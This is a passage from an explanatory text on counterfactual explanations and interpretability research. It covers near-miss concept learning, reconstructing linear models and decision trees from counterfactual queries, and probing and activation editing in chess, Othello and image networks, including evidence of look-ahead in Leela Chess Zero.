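If a provider shows people several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, it still chooses which ones. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, would instead let people test a limited number of changes of their own. They argue that the usual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation, and often don't give people enough grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. With her own tests, the woman in the example could find out what the model would have decided if only her gender were different. The limit protects the provider, because someone who can try enough changes may be able to reconstruct the model, as Barocas and colleagues warn.

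## How many counterfactuals does it take to recover a rule?

The number of counterfactuals someone needs to reconstruct a model depends mostly on what they already know about its form. A single counterfactual can reveal an entire linear model, but any finite number can leave someone as unsure about a completely flexible model as they were before. Researchers were studying a version of this problem by 1970, using a program that learned what an arch is.

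### Near misses

The program comes from Winston's doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). It turned each scene of toy blocks into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches", and stored a network of this kind as its definition of a concept. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a teacher taught it the concept of an arch in four scenes:

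| Scene | Teacher's label | Effect on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks, standing apart, with a brick on top | arch | The program stores the description |
| The same, but the uprights touch | not an arch | The uprights must not touch |
| The same blocks, but the uprights don't support the third | not an arch | The uprights must support the top block |
| The first scene with a wedge on top | arch | The top can be any prism |

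The second and third scenes are near misses. Each differs from an arch in only one kind of relation, so the program could attribute the failure to that relation and add a "must" condition after a single example. If the uprights had touched and also failed to support the top, either fault could have been the reason, and the program would have had no basis for choosing between them.

In *Lecture 15*, an MIT lecture from 2010, Winston points out that near misses always narrow the definition and positive examples always broaden it. Counterfactuals of an arch are all near misses, so they show what the concept requires but not which details can vary, such as the shape of the top. To find that out, a researcher also needs changed inputs that keep the same output, like the back-rank mate with a knight instead of a pawn on f7.

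A teacher must already know the concept to choose scenes that fail in just one respect. Minsky and Papert warn that the result depends heavily on the choice of examples and their order, and that a bad order could mislead the program irreparably. They also imagine a child with no teacher, who can only tell whether a structure makes a good obstacle for a toy car. The child could learn much the same rule by experimenting, but probably not in four attempts.

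A researcher studying a network is in a similar position to the child, because the network labels any input but doesn't identify the instructive ones. A counterfactual search chooses inputs by their distance from the original instead of by relations. Taking the brick off an arch is one kind of difference in Winston's description, but it could change thousands of pixels in a photograph.

### Near misses from a rule that is already known

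Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss Approach*, work in the opposite direction, from the rule to the near miss. Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules, such as this one:

grandfather(A, B) ← male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B)

It means that A is B's grandfather if A is male and has a child, C, who is a parent of B. In the example family, Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and is the father of Tom, who is Kate's father. The method, GENME, looks for near misses as follows:

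1. Replace a condition in the rule with its opposite, such as "male" with "female".
2. Search the family for people who fit the changed rule but not the original one.
3. Rank the results by how many of the three people, A, B and C, differ from the original case.

The closest near miss is Jodie, Tom's mother, because only A changes. She fits every condition except being male. Replacing both "parent" conditions with "child" gives Mat, Ian's grandson. The family's ten members form 100 ordered pairs, four of which are a grandfather and his grandchild. GENME found eight near misses among the other 96, four pairs of a grandmother and grandchild and four of a grandson and grandparent.

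GENME can't recover an unknown rule because it needs the rule as input. The designer also has to supply the opposites, since "not large" could mean either small or medium. GENME can also label too many candidates as near misses. Given a rule for spotting files that a user could delete, it labelled 68 of 80 candidates near misses, so most of the narrowing came from the ranking.

Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people to rate the helpfulness of explanations from 1 to 5. For understanding the grandfather concept in general, the rule scored 4.97 and the near miss 2.93. For understanding what the concept excludes, the near miss scored 4.30 and the rule 2.95. These ratings are opinions, and most adults already know what a grandfather is, so the study doesn't show that near misses teach anyone a new concept.

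### Rules that list requirements

Winston's definition of an arch is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. *Concept Learning*, an analysis from the universities of Edinburgh and Bonn, argues that his program in effect learns conjunctions. The assumption that concepts are conjunctions largely explains how the program could learn from so few scenes.

In the model with three yes-or-no features, the three counterfactuals of 111 leave 16 possible rules, but only one if we assume that the rule is a conjunction. Eight conjunctions accept 111, one for each set of features that the rule might require. Each counterfactual shows that one more feature is required, which halves the number of remaining conjunctions, from eight to four to two to one. The one left is "all three are true". The rule "an odd number are true" also fits all three counterfactuals, but it isn't a conjunction.

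The same reasoning works for any number of features. If a conjunction requires k features, an accepted case has exactly k one-feature counterfactuals, and together these identify every required feature. To check that the list is complete, the researcher can ask for a counterfactual that leaves those k features unchanged. None exists, so k + 1 requests are enough.

Whether a rule is a conjunction also depends on the terms used to state it. The back-rank mate is a conjunction of conditions such as "the king has no escape square" and "nothing can capture the rook on e8". A list of what stands on each square can't replace those conditions, because a knight on f7 can block the king's escape as well as a pawn can, and the mirrored mate uses different squares. A chess network receives the position square by square, so its counterfactuals are expressed in these less convenient terms.

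### Linear models

Suppose the loan applicant knows that the bank uses a linear score and measures straight-line distance, but doesn't know the weights. In units of $10,000, their income is 3 and their debts are 2, and the bank tells them that the closest successful applicant has an income of 3.8 and debts of 1.6.

The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, so the change reveals the direction of the boundary. Income rises by 0.8 and debt falls by 0.4, so the weights on income and debt are in the ratio 2 to −1. The counterfactual also lies on the boundary, with an income of 3.8 and a debt of 1.6, so the threshold is 2 × 3.8 − 1.6 = 6. The applicant now knows the entire rule, which is that the bank grants a loan whenever 2 × income − debt is at least 6. With 20 features, one counterfactual would likewise reveal the ratios of all 20 weights.

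Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove this for every distance measure that is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no corners. If x is the original input and x′ the counterfactual, the weights a and threshold b are

a = ∇‖x′ − x‖ and b = a · x′

up to a common factor that doesn't affect the decisions. Here ∇ stands for the gradient of the distance measure. For straight-line distance, it is simply the change x′ − x divided by its length.

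The sum of absolute changes does have corners, and a counterfactual found with it reveals less about the rule. Under this distance, the applicant's closest counterfactual is an income of 4 with the same debts. This gives one point on the boundary and shows that income counts at least as much as debt, but not how much debt counts, if at all. A second request, for someone with an income of 3 and debts of 4, returns an income of 5, and the line through the two points is the boundary.

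For p features and a distance such as the sum of absolute changes, Otto and colleagues' method normally needs p + 1 counterfactuals. The first shows the direction in which counterfactuals move, and the others supply p independent points on the boundary. A lender whose model uses 20 features would therefore reveal the model after sending 21 letters with one counterfactual each, compared with one letter under straight-line distance.

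The lender can also issue robust counterfactuals, which stay valid under any further change up to a fixed size. These lie slightly beyond the boundary. For them, Otto and colleagues' method also needs one ordinary prediction per counterfactual, which doubles the number of queries. Their results also cover logistic regression, a common model for credit decisions, because its boundary is linear too.

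A recipient who knows that the model is linear can use even weak counterfactuals to work out its predictions for other inputs, as with the single-test tree, because a straight boundary can cross a straight line at most once.

### Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree can have many boundaries, but each lies at a fixed value of one feature. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this to reconstruct trees and tree ensembles exactly. They assume access to a service that accepts any imaginary input together with a region to search. It returns the closest counterfactual in that region or reports that there is none. Their algorithm keeps a list of unexplored regions, which at first contains only the whole input space:

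1. Take a region from the list and request the closest counterfactual to its centre.
2. If there is one, cut the region in two at the value where the counterfactual differs from the centre, and add both parts to the list. If several features differ, cut along each of them.
3. If there is none, give the entire region the same label as its centre.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

Suppose a bank's tree grants a loan if savings are above 4 and debts are at most 7, in thousands of dollars, and both can range from 0 to 10. The algorithm proceeds like this:

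| Query | Region | Centre (savings, debts) | Prediction | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 5, 5 | grant | savings fall to 4 |
| 2 | Savings up to 4 | 2, 5 | refuse | none |
| 3 | Savings above 4 | 7, 5 | grant | debts rise past 7 |
| 4 | Savings above 4, debts up to 7 | 7, 3.5 | grant | none |
| 5 | Savings above 4, debts above 7 | 7, 8.5 | refuse | none |

Three of the five answers are "none", and these complete the reconstruction. Each one certifies the label of every point in a region .

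This tree has two thresholds. With n thresholds, even someone who already knew the tree would need at least 2n + 1 queries to confirm it. The algorithm may need many more, up to

2(1 + n/p)^p − 1

where p is the number of features that have thresholds. For 20 thresholds this is 241 queries if they are spread evenly over two features, but 118,097 if they are spread over ten. The worst case resembles a chessboard, where every cell needs its own check. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that works by repeatedly dividing the space can guarantee a better ratio to the minimum.

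In their experiments the numbers were much smaller. They trained random forests, a type of tree ensemble, on the COMPAS data about reoffending. A forest of five trees with about 487 nodes in total took 74 queries on average, and one of 100 trees with about 6,855 nodes took 130. Across all the forests, doubling the number of nodes increased queries by only about 30%. Large forests contain a lot of redundancy, and a much smaller tree can represent the same function. COMPAS is also an easy case, because the models used only five features, each with a limited set of values.

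Earlier methods used counterfactuals as extra training examples for a copy of the model. On the same forests, these copies agreed with the original on 98% to 100% of the test data after 3,000 queries, but without any guarantee. In most comparisons, they did better with DiCE's weak counterfactuals than with strong ones. Khouna and colleagues suggest this is because DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied, since they don't all lie next to a boundary. Ordinary training also doesn't use the proof that comes with a strong counterfactual.

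Assuming the wrong form for a model can lead to a false rule. Someone who mistook the bank's tree for a linear model would see that debts didn't change in the table's first counterfactual and conclude that the bank lends to anyone with more than $4,000 in savings. A second counterfactual, from an input with higher debts, could expose the mistake.

### Smallest changes and sufficient reasons

Another way to explain a prediction is to list features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, call such a set of features a sufficient reason.

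The following table lists the smallest changes that alter the prediction and the smallest sufficient reasons for it, under the rule "A, B and C are all true". A set of features counts as smallest here if it stops working when any one feature is left out.

| Input | Output | Smallest changes | Smallest sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | accept | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A, B, C} |
| 011 | reject | {A} | {A} |
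| 001 | reject | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| 000 | reject | {A, B, C} | {A}, {B}, {C} |

In every row, each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with, or "hits", each set of features whose change alters the prediction. This is true of any model, because the features in a sufficient reason guarantee the prediction, so a change that leaves them all untouched can't alter it.

Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason, some change within that set must alter the prediction. This is because the features outside the set can't include a complete sufficient reason, so they don't guarantee the prediction. The smallest changes that alter the prediction are therefore exactly the smallest sets that include a feature from every sufficient reason. By the same argument, the smallest sufficient reasons are exactly the smallest sets that include a feature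 from every change that alters the prediction.

Someone with a complete list of the smallest changes can therefore work out the smallest sufficient reasons, or the reverse, without querying the model again. In an earlier example, the smallest changes were {A} and {B, C}. A sufficient reason has to include A and at least one of B and C, so the smallest ones are {A, B} and {A, C}. The closest counterfactual alone would have shown only that A belongs to every sufficient reason.

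This duality applies to one input at a time. Under the rule "an odd number are true", the input 111 has the same smallest changes and the same sufficient reason as in the table, so translating between changes and reasons doesn't help to tell the rules apart.

Sufficient reasons can also be very large. If changing a single square can prevent the back-rank mate, every sufficient reason for the mate must include that square. Adding a black rook on any of 22 empty squares would prevent the mate, as would removing any of the three pawns. A sufficient reason must therefore include at least 25 of the 64 squares. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research showing that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

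### Large networks

A researcher rarely knows in advance that a large network computes a conjunction, a linear score or a small tree. According to Otto and colleagues, the number of queries needed for a complete reconstruction is unknown for many kinds of model. If a network could classify chess positions as yes or no in any pattern, the only certain way to recover its rule would be to try every position.

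Many networks have a known form on a small scale, because they are linear within each flat-sided region. If an exact straight-line counterfactual falls inside a flat piece of the boundary, it reveals the direction of that piece, as it does for the loan score. But it doesn't show where the piece ends or how many others there are.

Sufficient reasons are no easier to find. Koriche and Bounia report that deciding whether a neural network's prediction has a sufficient reason of a given size belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems. Approximating the smallest sufficient reason is also intractable in general.

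Koriche and Bounia propose a less demanding goal, which is to find a few features that largely determine the output across all inputs. This requires no knowledge of the model's form. They score a set of features by the probability that two random inputs get the same label if they agree on those features. Under "an odd number are true", two inputs that agree on A and B get the same label only 50% of the time. Under "all three are true", they do so 87.5% of the time, although even two unrelated inputs match 78% of the time because this rule rejects almost everything. The score therefore distinguishes two rules that the counterfactuals of 111 could not tell apart.

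The method needs only the model's outputs and guarantees that the chosen features score close to the best possible. In tests on neural networks, it found the best set more often than a simpler method that adds one feature at a time. But it returns a list of features without the rule that connects them, and it assumes that features vary independently, which chess pieces don't. The upper bound on its running time grows with (ck/ε)^k, where k is the number of features to find, c the number of values each can take and ε the permitted error. For five squares with 13 possible contents each and an error of 0.1, this expression is more than 100 trillion.

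In practice, a researcher has to guess the form of the rule. The researcher or a language model can propose a rule that fits several counterfactuals, stated in terms of checks and escape squares instead of single squares. The researcher then has to test it on positions not used to find it, including ones far from the original, such as the mirrored mate.

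## Can the smallest change be aimed at a concept inside the network?

If a probe can detect a concept such as "a queen is under attack" in a network's activations, a computer can search for the smallest change to the board that makes the probe detect it. The search then targets a concept instead of a different move or result. What this change reveals depends on whether the probe detects the concept itself or something that usually accompanies it, and on whether the network uses what the probe detects.

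### Reading a concept from activations

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero's chess network, in which each of 20 layers computes 16,384 activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe has the form

p = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the list of activations in one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

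average of (p − c)² + λ · (sum of the absolute weights + |b|)

where the average runs over many positions and c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The term with λ pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small number of activations. For concepts with a graded value, such as how mobile a player's pieces are, the probe omits σ.

The concepts were parts of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, plus 116 others, such as pins and forks, that a program could check. The positions came from 100,000 human games. For each yes-or-no concept, half the training and test positions contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

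For comparison, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board encoding. The network's layers can't add information about a position, because they compute everything from the input. They can only put the information into a form that a simple probe can read, and the comparison measures how much they do this.

### Where and when the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network during a million training steps and probed every layer of each copy:

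| Concept | Where and when probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | Poorly before 16,000 steps; from 64,000 steps, probes predicted over 75% of its variation after ten layers |
| Check, or a possible queen capture | Increasingly well over the early layers |
| The opponent threatens mate in one | Increasingly well through the whole network |
| Material imbalance, overall threats | Best in an early layer, then much worse |
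| Number of pawns on the bishop's colour | Poorly everywhere |

Many concepts became easier to read starting at about 32,000 training steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. The rise over the early layers is gradual because each computation combines information only from adjacent squares, so the network needs several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the other end of a diagonal.

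The result for mate threats suggests that the network accounts for at least one future move without the search program that normally accompanies it. The declines are harder to interpret, because the network may have used the information and then discarded it, or later layers may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar pattern in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while deeper layers matched them less closely.

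### What else might the probe be reading?

McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 most extreme cases in which a probe for Stockfish's evaluation was too favourable to White. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. The probe had apparently picked up the possible capture, which Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to include because its search plays such exchanges out.

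A probe may detect a confounder, a different property that often occurs with the concept. McGrath and colleagues warn that a high score can't rule this out. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't help if the confounder occurs with the concept in those positions too.

Changing only the concept would solve this, but that is often impossible on a chessboard. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which shields its king from an attacker. Suppose a white bishop attacks Black's queen, and Black's king stands behind the queen on the same diagonal. Moving the queen off the diagonal makes "White can capture the queen" false, but it also makes "Black is in check" true. Removing the bishop avoids the check, but it changes the material balance and ends every other threat the bishop was making.

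### Searching for an input that satisfies the probe

Concept backpropagation, the method by Hammersborg and Strümke, uses the probe to guide a search through inputs. It minimises

λ₁ · |P(L(s′)) − o| + λ₂ · d(s, s′)

where s is the original input, s′ the changed one, L(s′) the activations in the chosen layer, P the probe and o the output wanted from the probe. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a probe for the concept on one layer, then keep both the network and the probe fixed.
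2. Choose o, for example 1 for "concept present".
3. Run the same downhill search as Wachter and colleagues, tracing the effect of each change through the probe and the layers below it.

The probe's output replaces the network's as the target, so the result is a counterfactual for the probe, and the network's prediction may stay the same.

Hammersborg and Strümke first tried the method on a small network trained on California housing data. Their concept was the number of bedrooms per occupant, and the search made these changes in five cases:

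| Case | Rooms per household | Bedrooms per household | Occupants per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.999 | +1.560 | −0.223 |
| 2 | +5.067 | +0.811 | −1.216 |
| 3 | +1.797 | +1.803 | −5.696 |
| 4 | −0.003 | 0.000 | −0.798 |
| 5 | −0.007 | +0.001 | −17.494 |

The concept doesn't involve the total number of rooms, but the search raised that number in three cases. Hammersborg and Strümke conclude that the network entangles rooms with bedrooms and occupants, although ordinary probing might suggest that it represents the ratio separately.

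The relative sizes of the changes can also show how sensitive the probe is to each feature. The search used straight-line distance, so the closest change points in the direction where the probe's output rises fastest, as it did for the loan score. If the search reached a minimum and the table uses the same units, the probe in case 1 was nearly six times as sensitive to rooms as to bedrooms. A probe that depended only on the ratio would not respond to rooms.

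This doesn't prove that the network is responsible. Homes with more rooms usually have more bedrooms, so a probe trained on ordinary homes may not learn to distinguish the two, even if the network does.

The result also depends on the weights λ₁ and λ₂. In a test on small pictures of clothing, Hammersborg and Strümke searched for lighter versions of a garment. Raising λ₂ from 0.1 to 5 with λ₁ fixed at 1 produced very different pictures.

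### Why did irrelevant pieces change?

For chess on a 6 × 6 board, Hammersborg and Strümke searched for positions with a greater threat to a queen. They used two binary masks, like the one in their piece-importance method. One mask, s⁻, removes pieces and the other, s⁺, adds them:

s′ = (s − s⁻) + s⁺

The distance is the number of pieces added and removed, plus a penalty from a second network trained to recognise illegal positions. The penalty comes from a network because its output has a gradient for the search to follow, which the legality rules lack.

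Most searches succeeded, though failures were more common than with the other kinds of input. Many of the successful searches also changed pieces that seemed to have nothing to do with the queen. One removed a white rook and a black knight for no apparent reason. Hammersborg and Strümke strongly suspect that the cause is the discreteness of chess, which makes good changes hard to find, but they allow that it could instead be how the network represents the concept.

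The formula helps to separate these explanations. Every removed piece increases the distance, so at a true minimum an edit remains only if it improves the probe's output or the legality score enough to outweigh the added distance. If removing the rook did neither, the search must have stopped too early, as Hammersborg and Strümke suspect. If it improved the probe's output, the probe is tracking something other than the threat. For example, queens may come under attack more often on emptier boards, and a probe that had learned this would respond to any removal. The housing search also made changes unrelated to its concept, even though its inputs were continuous, so discrete inputs can't be the only possible cause.

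A researcher could test this by putting the rook back and running the probe again. If the probe's output stays the same and the position is still legal, the search didn't need to remove the rook.

The published examples don't show whether the probe detects threats to the queen or something else. An exhaustive search would be more conclusive, and the small board makes it feasible. With at most 12 alternative contents for each of the 36 squares, there are at most 432 one-square changes, 90,720 two-square changes and about 12.3 million three-square changes. Checking them all at 10,000 positions a second would take about 21 minutes. Adding one piece is often enough to attack a queen. If the probe's output doesn't change after such additions but does change when an unrelated rook is removed, the probe isn't detecting threats to the queen.

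### Changing the activations instead of the board

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by editing the network's activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello-GPT, a small language model they trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input listed the moves but did not show the board. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

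Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the network's best layer. Probes with the extra layer were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was not linear. But the linear probes had failed because of how the researchers defined the concept. Later work found that linear probes succeed if the labels describe discs from the point of view of the player to move, instead of as black or white.

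The edit changes what the probe reads for one square, for example from white to black. If z is the list of activations and E is the probe's error relative to the desired board, the computer repeats the step

z′ = z − α · ∂E/∂z

where α sets the size of the step. Later layers partly undid an edit made in only one layer, so Li and colleagues repeated it in each of the following layers. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves:

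| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each row covers 1,000 cases. The predictions followed the edited board almost perfectly, which is strong evidence that the network uses this representation. No search through inputs could test the boards in the second row, because no legal sequence of moves leads to them.

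Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, obtained similar results in chess. They trained a language model on 94 million games and used linear probes to read what stood on each square. In one example, White has moved the king's pawn to e4 and Black has moved the queen's pawn to d5, where White can capture it. The model gave this capture a probability of 75.8%. They then edited the activations as if Black had left the queen's pawn on d7 and moved the king's pawn to e5, which would block White's pawn. The capture's probability became negligible, and the model gave the highest probability to moving White's queen's pawn.

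They repeated this about 500,000 times with a simpler edit, which erased the piece the model was about to move. Afterwards, the model put 88.8% of its probability on moves that were legal without that piece, compared with 41% without an edit. Random edits of the same size left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the edit's direction mattered, not just its size. Replacing the activations with those from a few moves later, a form of activation patching, worked less well. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to break activations down into many separate features, were barely better than no edit.

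The best direction for measuring a concept from a network's activations may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept gets stronger. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses both directions to explain image classifiers. Suppose one activation equals the strength of a concept plus an unrelated signal, and a second activation equals the unrelated signal alone. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. But when the concept gets stronger, only the first activation rises. An edit along the probe's weights would also lower the second activation, changing the unrelated signal.

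For a linear probe with output z, the writing direction can be estimated as

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

where x stands for the activations. In the example, this gives 1 and 0 if the two signals vary independently. Doumanoglou and colleagues recommend this direction for testing how a concept affects predictions, and the probe's weights for finding where in an image the concept appears. Davis and colleagues edited along the probe's weights and still got good results, so the difference doesn't always matter much.

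### Does an accurate probe point to an important concept?

These edits mostly concerned the contents of single squares. For broader concepts, a researcher might hope that the most readable ones are also the most important for playing well. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested this on the neural network in Stockfish 15.1. For each of six concepts, they retrained the network without any positions that contained it. The retrained program then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data, and its loss of playing strength, in Elo rating points, measured the concept's importance:

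| Concept left out of training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was deliberately pointless, and its loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Probe accuracy was only moderately correlated with importance, at 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for small neural networks. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was about twice as important.

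The correlation rose to 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones when Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much a probe's accuracy fell after they retrained the network without the concept. This makes sense because a probe may detect from the activations that a player has two knights even if the network has never learned what they are worth.

With only six concepts, a correlation at least as strong as 0.73 would occur about one time in ten even if probe accuracy had nothing to do with importance. Leaving a concept out of training may also remove related knowledge. The network trained without bishop-pair positions undervalued a second bishop, as expected, but the one trained without knight-pair positions overvalued a second knight.

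A low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a concept is absent, either. Pálsson and Björnsson trained another network to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and rebuild the positions from them. As the network improved, a linear probe became worse at detecting from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The numbers must still have contained that information, because the rebuilt positions did.

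### Counterfactuals described in concepts

With images, researchers can also change a concept in the picture itself and see whether the classifier's output changes. Bjøru and colleagues did this for a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. Their method has three parts:

1. A causal model describes how the concepts affect one another, for example that ageing makes grey hair more likely.
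2. An image generator redraws the photograph with the new concepts.
3. The classifier labels the new picture.

The result is a probability of sufficiency, the chance that changing the concept would have been enough to change the label. Among people labelled young who didn't have grey hair, adding grey hair was enough in 31.8% of cases (58.0% for men and 18.1% for women). Adding glasses to people without them was enough in only 0.2% of cases.

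The causal model matters when one concept affects others. In one example, the generator made a woman look older, but the classifier labelled her old only when the new picture also had grey hair or glasses. If the concepts were independent, the probability that ageing her would change the label would be zero. The causal model allows for the chance that ageing also brings grey hair or glasses, which raises the probability to 12.1%.

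Scores based on activations can differ greatly from counterfactual results. TCAV, a widely used method, finds a concept's direction with a probe, then counts how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a label. Bjøru and colleagues compared the two methods on a second classifier, which labels faces as attractive or not. For young women labelled unattractive, adding arched eyebrows was enough to change the label in 3.4% of cases. The TCAV score for arched eyebrows, among women with that label, was 99.5%. A small step can raise a score without changing the label. Bjøru and colleagues add that TCAV learns its directions from ordinary photographs, where arched eyebrows may occur with other features, whereas the generator is meant to change only the eyebrows.

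*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes CAVLI, a method that leaves the image unchanged. To find out whether a classifier recognises a cow partly by the grass around it, CAVLI measures how much the regions most associated with grassland overlap with the regions most involved in the decision. A large overlap shows that the grassy regions matter, but the classifier may be responding to something else in them, such as their colour.

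The method of Bjøru and colleagues tests such possibilities more directly, but its results depend on the generator and the causal model. They used a language model to help decide which concepts cause which. Their generator drew grey hair relatively poorly, which may have affected some labels. It also treats age as either young or old. When it adds grey hair to someone who looks almost old, it may also make the face look younger, so the face as well as the hair could change the label.

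## What have pairs of nearly identical positions shown about chess and Go networks?

When one edit to a chess position changes a network's move, there are usually several possible explanations. Researchers can rule some out by choosing edits that test a specific hypothesis and repeating the test on thousands of positions. They have used this approach to investigate whether a chess network works out future moves before choosing the current one. In Go, pairs of nearly identical positions have helped explain why programs far stronger than any human lose to an opponent that a beginner can beat.

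### Does a chess network look ahead?

A chess program normally looks ahead by searching, trying moves and replies and evaluating the resulting positions. A policy network on its own doesn't search but computes move probabilities in a single pass through its layers, so it might rely only on patterns in the current position, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, had nevertheless learned to look ahead.

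Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word, so a researcher can alter what the network has computed about a single square. Jenner and colleagues also retrained the network to work without earlier positions, so they could edit a position without having to create a history to match.

The test needed puzzles that are hard to solve from simple patterns. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. They compared Leela, which has 109 million adjustable numbers, with a smaller chess network that has 390,000. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at least 50% and the small network gave each of them at most 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, which favoured puzzles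 with an obvious reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of these puzzles, White's knight moves to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. The hypothesis was that Leela computes the third move in advance and stores information about it at the square where the piece will land, here h4.

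### Choosing the edit

Each puzzle needed a partner, a nearly identical position in which the winning move no longer works. A program chose it as follows:

1. Generate the boards that differ by one added pawn, one removed pawn, or one other piece moved to an empty square, and discard the illegal ones. This typically leaves a few hundred.
2. Keep the boards on which Leela gives the original winning move a probability below 10%.
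3. Discard the boards on which the small network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a fall of 0.2 takes a probability of 10% to about 8%.
4. Discard the boards that Leela evaluates as clearly better for the player, because there the move may have lost probability only to an even stronger one.
5. Of the remaining boards, choose the one that changes the small network's move probabilities least.

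Each chosen board is a valid counterfactual because Leela's preferred move changes. The program searches for an edit that affects a strong network's output but hardly affects a weak one's, rather than for the closest counterfactual. For example, if a new enemy pawn attacks the square where the first move lands, even the weak network's output tends to change, so step 3 removes that board. The remaining edits are more likely to matter because of something later in the line.

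### Activation patching

Leela's outputs for the two boards show only that the edit matters. To find out where in the network its effect appears, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another:

1. Run the network on the edited board and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original board, but in one layer replace the activations for one square with the stored ones.
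3. Let the later layers continue from there, and measure how far the log odds of the winning move fall.

They repeated this for every square and layer. A large fall means that the activations at that square contained information the network needed to choose the winning move, and that this information differed on the edited board.

In the early layers, the edited square had the largest effect because the two inputs differ there. In the last layers, the first move's landing square had the largest effect because the network computes a move's probability from its starting and landing squares. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square had a notably large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%.

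The researchers compared the effect for the third move's square with the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which is a strict comparison. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability from 50% to 37%.

Two further experiments supported the hypothesis. The first examined one of Leela's attention heads, which are components that move information between squares. This head often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. It has 4,096 weights for each position, one for every pair of squares. Setting only the weight for those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. In the second experiment, a probe predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, while probes trained on a copy of the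 network with random parameters reached only 15%.

A single pair would show only that h4 matters in one puzzle. The average over 22,500 puzzles supports a broader conclusion because the third move lands on different squares in different puzzles. These squares share a role in the winning line, and the researchers specified that role before measuring the effect.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they studied only difficult puzzles that it solves. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study doesn't explain how Leela computes the future moves. Comparison with the small network can only rule out patterns simple enough for that network to have learned, and a network nearly 300 times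 its size may have learned more elaborate ones.

### Longer and alternative lines

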